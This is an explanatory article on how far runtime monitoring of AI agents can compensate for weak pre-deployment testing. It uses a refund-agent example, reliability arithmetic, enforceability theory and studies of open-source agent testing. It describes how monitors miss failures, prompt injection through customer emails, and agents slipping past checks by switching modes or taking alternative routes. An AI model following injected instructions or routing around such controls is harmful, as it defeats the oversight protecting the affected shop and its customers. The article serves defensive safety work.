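# How well runtime monitoring compensates for inadequate pre-deployment testing of AI agents

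## What testing and monitoring an AI agent involve

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as an email account, a database or a payment system, that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Ordinary software called the harness runs the model's tool calls, stores its memory and enforces its permissions. Pre-deployment testing is every check developers make before the agent gets real users, data or permissions, from unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of harness code) to evaluations of how the model behaves. Runtime monitoring is the examination of an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions or effects while it runs, to detect failures. A team that tests little before release relies on monitoring to catch the failures that more testing could have prevented. How safe that is depends on what kinds of flaws the agent has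 and which of them can be detected from the data the monitor receives.

### A refund agent, from design to daily use

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and an employee must approve any refund above €100. When a customer's email arrives, the harness passes it to the model together with the policy. The model writes out some reasoning and requests a tool call, such as looking up the order. The harness runs the call and returns the result. The model then requests a refund of €40, and the harness forwards the request to the payment provider. Finally, the model drafts a reply to the customer, and the harness stores a note for next time.

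A trajectory is the full record of such a run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results. In *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on agent validation, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) represent a trajectory as a sequence of triples (sₜ, aₜ, mₜ), one for each step t. The state of the agent and its surroundings (the order, the policy, the stored notes) is s, the action is a, and m holds annotations such as timestamps and tool versions. They treat the whole sequence as the thing to judge, because a run that paid the customer twice can still end with a courteous and accurate email.

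Flaws can enter a system before anyone writes code. Suppose a refund policy doesn't cover customers whose bank has already returned their money. An agent that follows the policy exactly will pay them again, and it will pass any test whose correct answers come from the policy. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks whether the system matches its written specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what its users and operators need.

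The model has flaws from its training, which the shop probably had no part in. It may accept a customer's story too readily. It may also follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email, an attack called prompt injection.

Faults in the harness are more familiar. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects by hand and sorted them into 34 types. Mismatched data formats caused 28.0% of the faults, and changes in outside software that the projects depend on caused another 21.9%. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) traces 409 bugs to their causes. Of these, 48 occurred where the framework connects to the model, and in 25 of those the framework sent a request that the model's interface does not accept. Such a fault produces an error message at once, but many others do not. Shah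 and colleagues attribute this to weak error handling and sparse logs, which hide the cause. Their sample consists of faults that developers had already reported and closed, 234 of them in frameworks and only 37 in finished applications, so it helps locate flaws but is a poor guide to how often a working agent fails.

One pattern in their data is a wrong time value caused by a faulty date conversion. The refund agent could have this fault if the shop's records put the day before the month, but the harness treats the first number as the month unless it is above 12. The harness would then read a delivery date of 15 March correctly but read 5 March as 3 May.

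Overly broad permissions can also allow failures. If the shop's access key for the payment provider permits refunds of any size, the €100 limit exists only in the model's instructions.

The tests themselves can also miss faults. If every order in the test set happens to have a delivery date after the 12th of the month, the date code passes. Mirto and colleagues describe more general reasons why conventional tests fall short. An agent can take different sequences of actions from the same starting point, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it will pass again. For example, a support agent may choose different refund procedures for equivalent complaints. Components that work well separately can fail when combined. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" have no complete specification to test against, and a test environment leaves out much of what real customers and outside services do.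 Mirto and colleagues still consider unit and integration tests essential for the parts of the system that behave predictably.

Finally, the agent changes after release. The model's developer retires a version, the payment provider renames a field, the shop extends its refund window for Christmas, and old notes pile up in memory. Mirto and colleagues use the term evidence decay for what follows, when the test results on file no longer describe the current system, even if no release test ever fails. Only 14 of their 262 papers deal mainly with this problem, compared with 105 on behavioural evaluation. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classed all maintenance as a form of development. On that view, every update is a new release that needs its own testing, and a shop that tested its agent carefully in January may be running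 a largely untested one in June.

### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of the problem, here the line of code that reads dates in the wrong order. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, here a wrong delivery date in the agent's working data. A failure occurs when the service departs from correct service. For the parcel delivered on 5 March, the harness reads the date as 3 May. When the customer writes on 20 May, 76 days after delivery, the harness counts only 17 days, and the agent pays a refund that it should have refused.

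A fault can lie dormant for a long time, as this one does whenever the day is above 12. An error can also occur without causing a failure. If the same customer had written on 10 March, the harness would have placed the delivery nearly two months in the future, the 30-day check would still have let the request through, and the refund would have been correct by luck. A rule that no delivery date may lie in the future would catch the error in that harmless run and expose the fault before it caused a loss. The missing clause about bank reversals produces no such early sign. Avižienis and colleagues note that a flaw in the specification may become apparent only through its consequences.

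A failure is also a governance failure if the agent acted outside its authority, or if the people responsible failed to notice, stop or answer for what it did. For example, the agent might pay €400 without the employee's approval, or make a run of wrong payments that nobody at the shop notices or answers for.

### What a monitor reads and when it acts

A monitor's position in the system fixes what it can find.

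| What the monitor reads | Example in the refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hidden instructions in a customer's email | The date fault, which a perfectly innocent email can trigger |
| Reasoning | A written remark that the 30-day rule can wait | Anything the model does not write down |
| Tool calls | A request to refund €400 with no approval on record | A permitted call that rests on a wrong date |
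| Effects | Two payments for one order in the shop's accounts | Little that touches the accounts, but the money has already left |

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring framework that records a similar range of events: internal steps such as setting a goal or reading from memory, outward actions such as calling a tool, and messages between agents or to people. How much it receives depends on the agent's software. Some software reports each internal step, while other software exposes little beyond the tool calls, so the framework can't record the agent's reasoning.

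Checking an agent's record against fixed rules takes the fewest resources. In one of MI9's rules, a bank transfer puts the agent into a "pending approval" state, and the monitor reports a violation unless someone with a manager's role approves within 60 seconds. Such a rule is easy to audit but covers only the cases its author thought of. A second model can check things that no rule spells out, such as whether the agent's explanation to a customer fits the order. A model that reads the agent's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour is called a chain-of-thought monitor. A person can bring knowledge from outside the record, such as that a supplier shipped a bad batch last week, but people read too slowly to follow thousands of runs a day.

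A monitor's recall is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. Every monitor can make both kinds of mistake, so designers choose which to tolerate more. Wang and colleagues accept that their rule engine may miss a violation when events arrive late and out of order, because they consider wrongly halting a workflow the worse mistake in many cases. That choice might suit a shop that pays out €40 at a time better than a hospital.

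When a check runs matters as much as how accurate it is. A check before the action can prevent harm altogether, but it delays honest customers. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four conditions for a strong runtime control: the event is observable before it happens, the rule is definite enough to decide the case, the interruption is tolerable, and later review would come too late. The €100 limit meets all four, whereas "Treat customers fairly" is too vague to meet the second. Even a last-moment check can rely on outdated information, a problem that *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) addresses. For example, an employee approves a refund on Monday, the customer's bank returns the money on Tuesday, and the agent pays again on Wednesday with a valid permission and a genuine approval. The remedy is to compare the approval with the current state of the case just before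 the action runs.

Other monitors look for patterns across steps during a run, or examine logs and accounts afterwards. Monitors that act later have more evidence but can prevent less.

Enforcement means blocking, pausing or undoing an action because of what a monitor or rule found. Without it, detection does not change what the agent does. For example, MI9's 60-second rule protects the money only if the harness holds the transfer while the 60 seconds run. If the transfer goes out at once, the rule only raises an alarm about a payment already made. Wang and colleagues propose four grades of intervention. The mildest lets the agent continue under closer watch, with human checkpoints for risky decisions. The next lets it finish its current task but blocks new plans. The third withdraws particular tools or replaces them with read-only versions, and the strictest moves the agent into an isolated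 environment where tools return realistic responses but have no real effects. They prefer these grades to an immediate shutdown because stopping an agent halfway can itself cause damage. If the refund agent stops after the payment and before it marks the order as refunded, the next run may pay again.

### Compensation

Compensation is the reduction in harm that a monitor achieves on the failures which testing missed. It takes four steps.

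1. The failure is visible, meaning that it leaves a trace in something the monitor reads.
2. The monitor, or a person who looks at its output, recognises that trace as a failure.
3. Someone or something with the power to act responds in time. The detection delay, from the harmful action to the moment someone able to stop it knows of it, uses up part of the time available.
4. The response stops the damage or undoes it.

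Each step depends on the one before, so the chances of success multiply. For example, if each of the four steps works 90% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Mirto and colleagues draw a related distinction between observation, anomaly detection, intervention and recovery, and warn that treating them as one activity hides gaps.

The date fault shows how a chain can fail. The wrong payment is visible in the log, but a rule that enforces the 30-day window will probably take the delivery date from the harness, calculate 17 days and allow the payment. A rule that used the courier's records would calculate 76 days. If nobody built that rule, the error may surface at the quarterly audit, when the shop can do little except ask customers for its money back.

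Avižienis and colleagues use the related term "coverage" for the probability that a protective technique works given that a fault or error has occurred. They reserve "compensation" for the use of redundancy to mask an error. In their account, coverage is poor either because the protective mechanism has development faults or because the faults that occur differ from the ones its designers assumed. For instance, two parts that were supposed to fail independently may fail together. The 30-day rule has this second problem because it uses the harness's date. A team that tests both the agent and the monitor too little may therefore leave faults in both.

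### Two positions on how much monitoring can carry

Some writers argue that agents have to be controlled mostly at runtime. Wang and colleagues, at the bank Barclays, hold that many of the risks cannot be fully anticipated before deployment, because agents revise goals and chain tools together as they go. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) formalise this idea in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. A rule such as "no second refund on the same order" depends on the path, so it can only be checked during the run.

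*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum that had replies by April 2026, applies similar reasoning to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless alone, but together they form a typical pattern of data theft. The post concludes that oversight needs a recorded decision to allow each consequential action, send it to a person or refuse it.

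The number of possible runs lends this view some support. An agent with six tools that takes ten steps has 6¹⁰ possible sequences of tool calls, about 60 million, before counting the different amounts, customers and emails. But that number is not enough to establish the view, because exhaustive testing is generally impractical for ordinary software too, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, and testers cope by selecting inputs according to some criterion. The view also needs a reason to think that a sample of tested runs is a poor guide to the untested ones. Mirto and colleagues draw a different conclusion but offer better reasons: an agent's possible actions are open-ended, its tools and instructions interact through natural language that has no formal specification and can change silently, and its memory makes its behaviour depend on history.

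They conclude that runtime assurance is a necessary layer of validation, which they define broadly enough to include monitoring, but no substitute for the evidence that should surround it. They want each hazard to be traceable to a requirement, then to test scenarios and a monitor, and finally to a decision to intervene. In the refund shop, someone has to think of bank reversals before there can be a rule against double payment, and that person can write a test as easily as a monitor. A second model that checks for anything unusual would depend less on this foresight, but it would still need some account of what the shop considers wrong.

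None of these works measures how much pre-deployment testing a given amount of monitoring can replace. Wang and colleagues tested their framework on synthetic runs generated by a language model. Mirto and colleagues count papers without grading their quality and use constructed cases as examples. The Futurium post reports no data, and Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends it in the comments, also presents Vaara, an open-source tool for this purpose.

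In a comment under the post, Remy Wehrung objects that the deeper question is why anyone gave the data-reading agent those permissions together, and that runtime control should not replace accountability for the design. Sirkkavaara agrees that whoever grants permissions must justify them, but replies that nobody outside the company can check the justification without a record of what the agent did. Mirto and colleagues would add that, unless someone has stated in advance which changes invalidate the earlier evidence, a monitor can show that the agent's behaviour has shifted but not that the agent is no longer fit for use.

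## Theory: how much a monitor can add to a poorly tested agent

Elementary probability gives a first estimate of how much testing a monitor can replace, using only the agent's failure rate and the share of failures the monitor stops. Tests before release put an upper bound on the failure rate. The share of failures the monitor stops is harder to establish because it depends on how the monitor performs on failures that the tests missed.

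### What clean tests can show

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent n test requests and the agent handles every one correctly. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n. So 300 clean requests bound the failure rate at 1%, and 3,000 bound it at 0.1%. For a shop with 200 requests a day, 1% means two failures a day and 0.1% means one every five days. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the developers then fix the fault, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the agent has changed.

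The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) require each kind of case to occur exactly as often in testing as in operation, and they require a sound method of judging the answers. The refund agent's test set fails the first condition because it omits the dates that trigger the date fault. It also fails the second if its reference answers come from the policy that overlooks bank reversals, and even 3,000 test requests with no recorded failures would reveal neither flaw.

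Some failure rates are too low for any practical test to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so to see one failure, testers would have to run a single copy for 1.14 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way does not help enough. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. Extrapolating this trend, Butler and Finelli calculate that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and that finding the last one alone would take some 340,000 years. According to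 *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the drafters of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognise that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate by testing.

The limits of testing don't justify a shop stopping at 300 requests. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run fast. A system that receives one input a day, but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each, would need about 16 months of testing even for the aircraft target. The refund agent is closer to this case. Its target is far less strict, and developers can run thousands of simulated requests in parallel, although somebody still has to check the answers. But if an agent could delete a hospital's records, and the tolerable rate is one deletion in 10 million tasks, the developers would need 30 million test tasks without a deletion under the 3/n rule. They will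 need some protection besides testing.

### What a monitor adds if its recall is known

If a monitor stops a share s of the failures that testing missed, the bound on the remaining failure rate becomes (3/n) × (1 − s).

| Clean test requests | No monitor | Monitor stops half | Monitor stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

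After 300 clean requests, a monitor that stops 90% of failures lowers the bound on the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. Without a monitor, the shop would need 3,000 clean requests to reach the same bound. In general, a monitor that stops a share s of failures cuts the number of clean tests needed by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is ten at 90% but only two at 50%. This is the best theoretical argument for releasing an agent early and watching it closely. But the monitor can only scale down a bound established by testing. With no tests, the agent might fail on every request, and a monitor that stops 90% of failures would guarantee only that the failure rate is at most 10%.

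The calculation assumes that s is known, and s depends on both the monitor's recall and how often staff respond in time. If the monitor flags 90% of failures but staff act in time on only 60% of those, s is 54% and the bound is 0.46%.

It also counts all failures equally. If the agent makes nine wrong payments of €40 and one of €4,000, and the monitor stops only the nine small ones, it prevents 90% of the failures but only 8% of the loss. Since compensation is the reduction in harm, a shop should do the calculation separately for large and small payments.

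### Why the monitor may miss the same cases

The 90% must hold for the failures that survived testing, and those may be the hardest to recognise. Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the system follows the majority of the outputs. If the programs fail independently, they rarely fail together, and several fairly reliable versions can make one very reliable system. The cost of writing everything several times mostly limited the method to safety-critical work. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post, reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models have made code cheap.

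Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If failures at these rates had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed.

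One shared mistake was in deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one program failed on 231 tests and another on 37, all among the 231. If the better program had checked the worse one, it would have avoided this mistake on 194 of the 231 failures. If the worse program had checked the better one, it would have gone wrong on all 37.

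Knight and Leveson suggest several possible reasons for the overlap. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Compilers and tests may also catch individual slips but miss misunderstandings that many programmers share. If testing does filter faults this way, a monitor's recall will be lower on the remaining failures than on failures in general.

The experiment covered one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson do not claim that the result extends to other programs. Some proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the finding. A second opinion still has value, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that the same experiment showed considerable benefits on average. Two language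 models that learned from similar text may share more or fewer mistakes than two students do, and only measurement can show which.

Littlewood and Rushby give a general formula for two ordinary components, which applies here to an agent that fails with probability p_A and a monitor that misses with probability p_B:

P(agent fails and monitor misses) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that the agent and the monitor fail on each kind of case. Their covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the monitor.

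Suppose one refund request in ten is unusual, perhaps because the customer returned only part of the order. The agent fails on 10% of the unusual requests and on none of the others, so its overall failure rate is 1%. To test the monitor, the developers plant errors evenly across all requests. The monitor misses half of the errors in unusual requests and about 5.6% of those in ordinary ones. Its average miss rate is therefore 10%, and the developers record a recall of 90%. But all the real failures happen in unusual requests, where the monitor stops only half. The rate of unstopped failures is 0.5%, five times the 0.1% found by multiplying the failure rate by the average miss rate. The covariance accounts for the other 0.4 percentage points.

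A trial run without a joint failure may not reveal that the agent and monitor tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli describe program versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. Testers who ran them for a year would most likely see no joint failure. If they took this as proof that the versions fail independently, they would estimate the failure probability of a three-version system at about 3 in 100 million per hour, more than 300 times too low.

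### A rule simple enough to be perfect

Multiplication is easier to justify when the monitor is so simple that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection software had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup was a much simpler hard-wired system that could also shut the reactor down. For such a backup, engineers can ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that would make it fail on at least one demand.

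The reactor is unprotected only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. Whether the backup has a fault is fixed by its design, so a failure of the main system on a difficult demand does not make that fault any more likely. The probability that both fail is then at most p_A × p_B, where p_B is now the probability that the backup is imperfect. The bound needs no covariance term because it already assumes the worst about an imperfect backup.

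The shop's approval rule for refunds above €100 could meet these conditions, since it takes only a few lines of code and developers can check every path through them. Suppose the tests bound the rate of unapproved large refunds at 1%, and after a careful review the developers estimate a 5% chance that the rule contains a fault. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 0.05%. This figure partly reflects the developers' uncertainty, because the rule is either correct and stops every such refund, or faulty and may stop none.

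The bound comes with conditions:

- The code must stay fixed. Littlewood and Rushby say that if a final test reveals any failure, the claim of perfection is lost and engineers must replace the component. An update to the shop's rule likewise calls for a new review.
- Any part that the agent and the monitor share needs a term of its own. Suppose the agent makes late refunds on 1% of requests, 0.4 points of which come from the faulty date conversion, and the 30-day rule uses the same converted date. The bound is then 0.4% + 0.6% × 5% = 0.43%, and even a perfect rule could not bring it below 0.4%.
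- The result covers only the property that the rule checks. The approval rule offers no protection against 50 wrong refunds of €90.

A language model acting as monitor does not meet the main condition, because nobody can credibly claim that it will never miss a failure. Its probability of imperfection is therefore close to 1, and the bound is just the agent's own failure rate. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) likewise limits the simple product to cases where one component is simple enough to be possibly perfect. A model may still stop many failures that no fixed rule covers, but its developers have to justify it with measured recall and account for the covariance.

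Littlewood and Rushby report that aircraft guidelines let engineers do less to verify a system's main component, but only if they build its monitor to the strictest standard. A system that needs Level A, the highest level of assurance, can combine a main component built to Level C with a monitor built to Level A.

### What watching a run can enforce

Even a faultless monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rules. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it just before a violation. Such a mechanism can use only information about the run so far, not about what will happen next or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A violation of such a rule must be apparent after a finite number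 of steps, and nothing later in the run can undo it.

"Never pay twice for the same order" is a safety property, but "every approved refund eventually reaches the customer" is not, because at any given moment the payment may still be on its way. In a similar example from Schneider, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop.

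Rules that compare several runs also fall outside this class. Schneider's example is information flow. A program leaks a secret if its output would have been different had the secret been different. The same difficulty arises if the shop wants its agent to treat customers alike whatever their names, since no single run can break that rule. Before release, developers can test for this by sending the same complaint under two names and comparing the results. A monitor that blocks individual actions cannot make that comparison, because each real complaint reaches it only once. An analysis of thousands of logged runs might eventually find a difference in treatment, but by then customers would already have suffered from it.

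In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) also distinguish actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block the logins. It can't enforce a rule that every request must receive an answer within three minutes, because it can detect that the time has run out but can't stop time from passing. For the same reason, it can't enforce a deadline for paying refunds. Basin and colleagues mention more powerful monitors that can also insert actions. Such a monitor could pay the refund itself on the last day, but it would then be making refund decisions, which somebody would also have to test.

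Schneider's result also requires that the monitor can stop the agent and that the agent cannot alter the monitor. The developers must also find every route to the forbidden action. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages, which works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, however obscure. The refund agent might return money through the payment tool, issue store credit, generate a voucher code, or email a colleague with a request to pay. A rule that covers only the payment tool would miss the other three. Finding every route requires the same study of the system that good testing does.

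### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Every monitor needs some specification of what counts as wrong, so a requirement that the developers overlooked, such as the one about bank reversals, will usually be missing from the monitor too. If 30% of the failures that testing missed come from overlooked requirements, and the monitor stops none of these but 90% of the rest, it stops 63% overall. After 300 clean tests, the bound is then 0.37%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if the monitor stopped 90% of all the missed failures.

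Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the problem with an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the outputs of whichever seemed healthier. The computer in use had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could produce a warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. The designers had made the same mistake about what counts as a healthy computer in the requirements for both the control system and the warning system. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

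Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check safety properties of the whole system rather than repeat the requirements of its components. For the A340, they suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have raised an alarm much earlier. The shop could similarly require that the total money returned for an order, from every source, never exceed what the customer paid. Whoever writes this rule doesn't need to foresee every way a double payment might arise. But the rule works for bank reversals only if the monitor receives data from the bank, and someone has to realise that those data matter.

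### False alarms

Harmful actions are rare in most systems, so a monitor with good recall can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct.

The proportion of alerts that are true depends on how well the developers tested the agent. If 10,000 of the million actions were harmful, the same monitor would produce 9,000 true alerts and 9,900 false ones. Nearly half of its alerts would be true, but it would miss 1,000 harmful actions instead of 10. A high proportion of true alerts may therefore just mean that the agent often takes harmful actions.

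In the original example, half of the alerts would be real only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.009%, or one harmless action in 11,000. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alerts, but probably recall too. A second check on every alert, with the original recall and false-positive rate, would leave 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones. This assumes that the two checks err independently, an assumption that failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

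False alerts take up staff time if people review them, and they block legitimate actions if the harness enforces them automatically. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the total risk of a monitored system as the rate of missed failures times the cost of a missed failure, plus the rate of false alarms times the cost of a false alarm. If each harmful action costs the shop €400, stopping 90 of them saves €36,000, or about €3.60 for each of the 9,999 false alarms. If wrongly blocking a harmless action costs more than this in lost customers and staff time, the shop is better off without the automatic block.

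In some settings a false alarm can itself be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while during the recovery. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor indicator of the fault they wanted to detect and a risky response to it.

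### Testing the monitor

The 90% recall in these calculations needs its own evidence, and the 3/n rule shows how much. If developers plant 30 failures and the monitor stops all 30, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%. Multiplying this by the 1% bound from the 300 clean requests gives the 0.1% bound on unstopped failures, but with 90% confidence instead of the 95% for each bound alone. The confidence is lower because the doubts about the two estimates add up, according to a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo that Littlewood and Rushby cite.

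The false-positive rate takes longer to establish. To show that it is below 0.009%, the developers would need about 33,000 harmless actions without a false alert.

Planted failures are easy to produce, but the people who invent them already know what they are looking for, so a planted wrong refund will probably be more obvious than one that got past the release tests. Real failures would be better evidence, but an agent that fails on 1% of requests must process about 3,000 requests to produce 30 failures. The shop would have needed the same number of requests to establish the 0.1% bound without any monitor.

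A team can narrow the gap by planting failures in the kinds of cases where the agent does worst, including some failures devised by people who built neither the agent nor the monitor. It also has to test the response, for instance by checking that the harness holds a flagged payment until someone reviews it. Unless the team does both before release, it won't know the monitor's recall when the first customers arrive, and it will have no basis for choosing between the 0.1% and 0.5% bounds or for assuming that the monitor lowers the failure rate at all.

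## Studies of code: what developers test before release

Many agents are open source, so researchers can read the controls that limit what an agent may do and the tests its developers wrote. These projects commonly include controls but rarely include tests that try to break them. Much of the code that acts on the model's output also has little or no testing.

### Controls and the tests behind them

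Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 agent projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. To qualify, a project needed at least 100 stars (roughly, user bookmarks) in May 2026. It also had to call a language model, include something a user could run or install, and let the model take actions, such as editing files. Agents that write or maintain software make up 46% of the sample. The rest are personal assistants, research tools, browser agents and agents for particular fields.

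Reviewers read each project's code, settings, documentation and tests, and sorted what they found into four layers:

- execution surfaces, the routes by which the agent can act, such as a command line or a browser
- safeguards, such as a request for a person's approval
- testing artifacts, which include evaluations and benchmarks as well as ordinary tests
- risk scenarios, in which steps that are harmless alone could together reach something sensitive, as when text on a web page leads the agent to run a command

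Most projects have some safeguards. In 148 of them, the agent can run commands on the host computer, and 93% of those have an approval or authorization control. About 70% have a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can access, and 66% have rules about which actions the agent may take. Tests that challenge these controls are less common.

| Kind of test | Projects that have it (of 157) |
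|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (61%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (50%) |
| Prompt injection and other adversarial tests | 8 (5%) |

Conventional tests check ordinary functions, such as whether a file operation returns the right result. Security tests check that an action stays within a boundary, such as whether a browser agent is blocked from opening a prohibited site. Evaluations check whether the agent chooses sensible actions over one or more steps. Adversarial tests simulate prompt injection and similar attacks. Reviewers found 45 projects in which outside content could influence a later action, and 97.8% of them had no adversarial test for this problem.

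Developers therefore write runtime controls far more often than they test them against attacks. For example, a shop whose agent issues refunds would require approval for refunds above €100 and test that this rule holds a €400 refund, but it would not test whether an email could persuade the agent to send four €100 refunds instead.

A control may also cover one route and leave another open. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, can act through a command line, files, a browser, the web and plugins, and a check on one may not apply to the others. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes of this kind in 152 projects. In 123 projects, they saw a risk that the agent could avoid the usual check on an action by switching modes, for example from interactive to automatic. In one project, hexstrike-ai, a request could reach the host computer's command line without a login, and the reviewers found no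 sandbox. Dai and colleagues treat these findings as possible weaknesses to investigate, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

The counts show how many projects have a control, but not whether it works. A sandbox setting, for example, counts even if it would not contain a particular command. Dai and colleagues used language models to help find and summarise relevant files and had people check the results, but did not calculate how often independent reviewers agreed. The counts may also understate how much companies test, because private test suites and the model provider's controls do not appear in a public repository. To learn about those, researchers depend on what practitioners tell them, as in *Measuring Agents in Production*.

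Dai and colleagues recommend that every route to a powerful action have a test that fails if someone removes the control. Software engineers already have a general method for checking whether tests would fail after such a change.

### Coverage and mutation score

Suppose the code for the shop's approval rule looks like this:

```
def check_refund(amount, approved):
    status = "pay"
    if amount > 100 and not approved:
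        status = "hold"
    return status
```

Line coverage is the share of lines that run during the tests. A single test with an unapproved refund of €400 runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur during the tests. The condition after "if" can be true or false, and this test covers only the true case, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a second test with an unapproved refund of €40 raises branch coverage to 100%.

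Even with full coverage, the tests may miss a mistake. In mutation testing, a tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, called mutants, and reruns the tests on each one. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. The two tests above would catch only two of these four changes, for a mutation score of 50%.

| Change to the rule | €400, not approved | €40, not approved | Does a test fail? |
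|---|---|---|---|
| Replace ">" with "<" | Pays (wrong) | Holds (wrong) | Yes |
| Remove "not" | Pays (wrong) | Pays | Yes |
| Raise the limit from 100 to 300 | Holds | Pays | No |
| Ignore whether an employee approved | Holds | Pays | No |

With the third change, the agent could pay out €250 without approval and both tests would still pass.

### Ten widely used agents

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage and mutation scores for ten open-source agents. Each had at least 10,000 stars, a release within the previous 18 months and tests that the researchers could run. They concentrated on harness code that depends on the model's output. In the refund agent, this would include the code that reads the model's request for a €40 refund and forwards it to the payment provider, but not the code that sets up the connection to the model. On average, such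 code makes up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches, so it contains more decisions per line than the rest of the agent.

The developers' tests ran an average of 44% of these lines and 41% of the branches, and caught an average of 34% of the deliberate faults (the mutation score). About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran. For another 26%, tests ran the faulty code and still passed.

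| Agent | Main use | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | General purpose | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Aider | Coding | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| PR-Agent | Code review | 27% | 26% | 17% |
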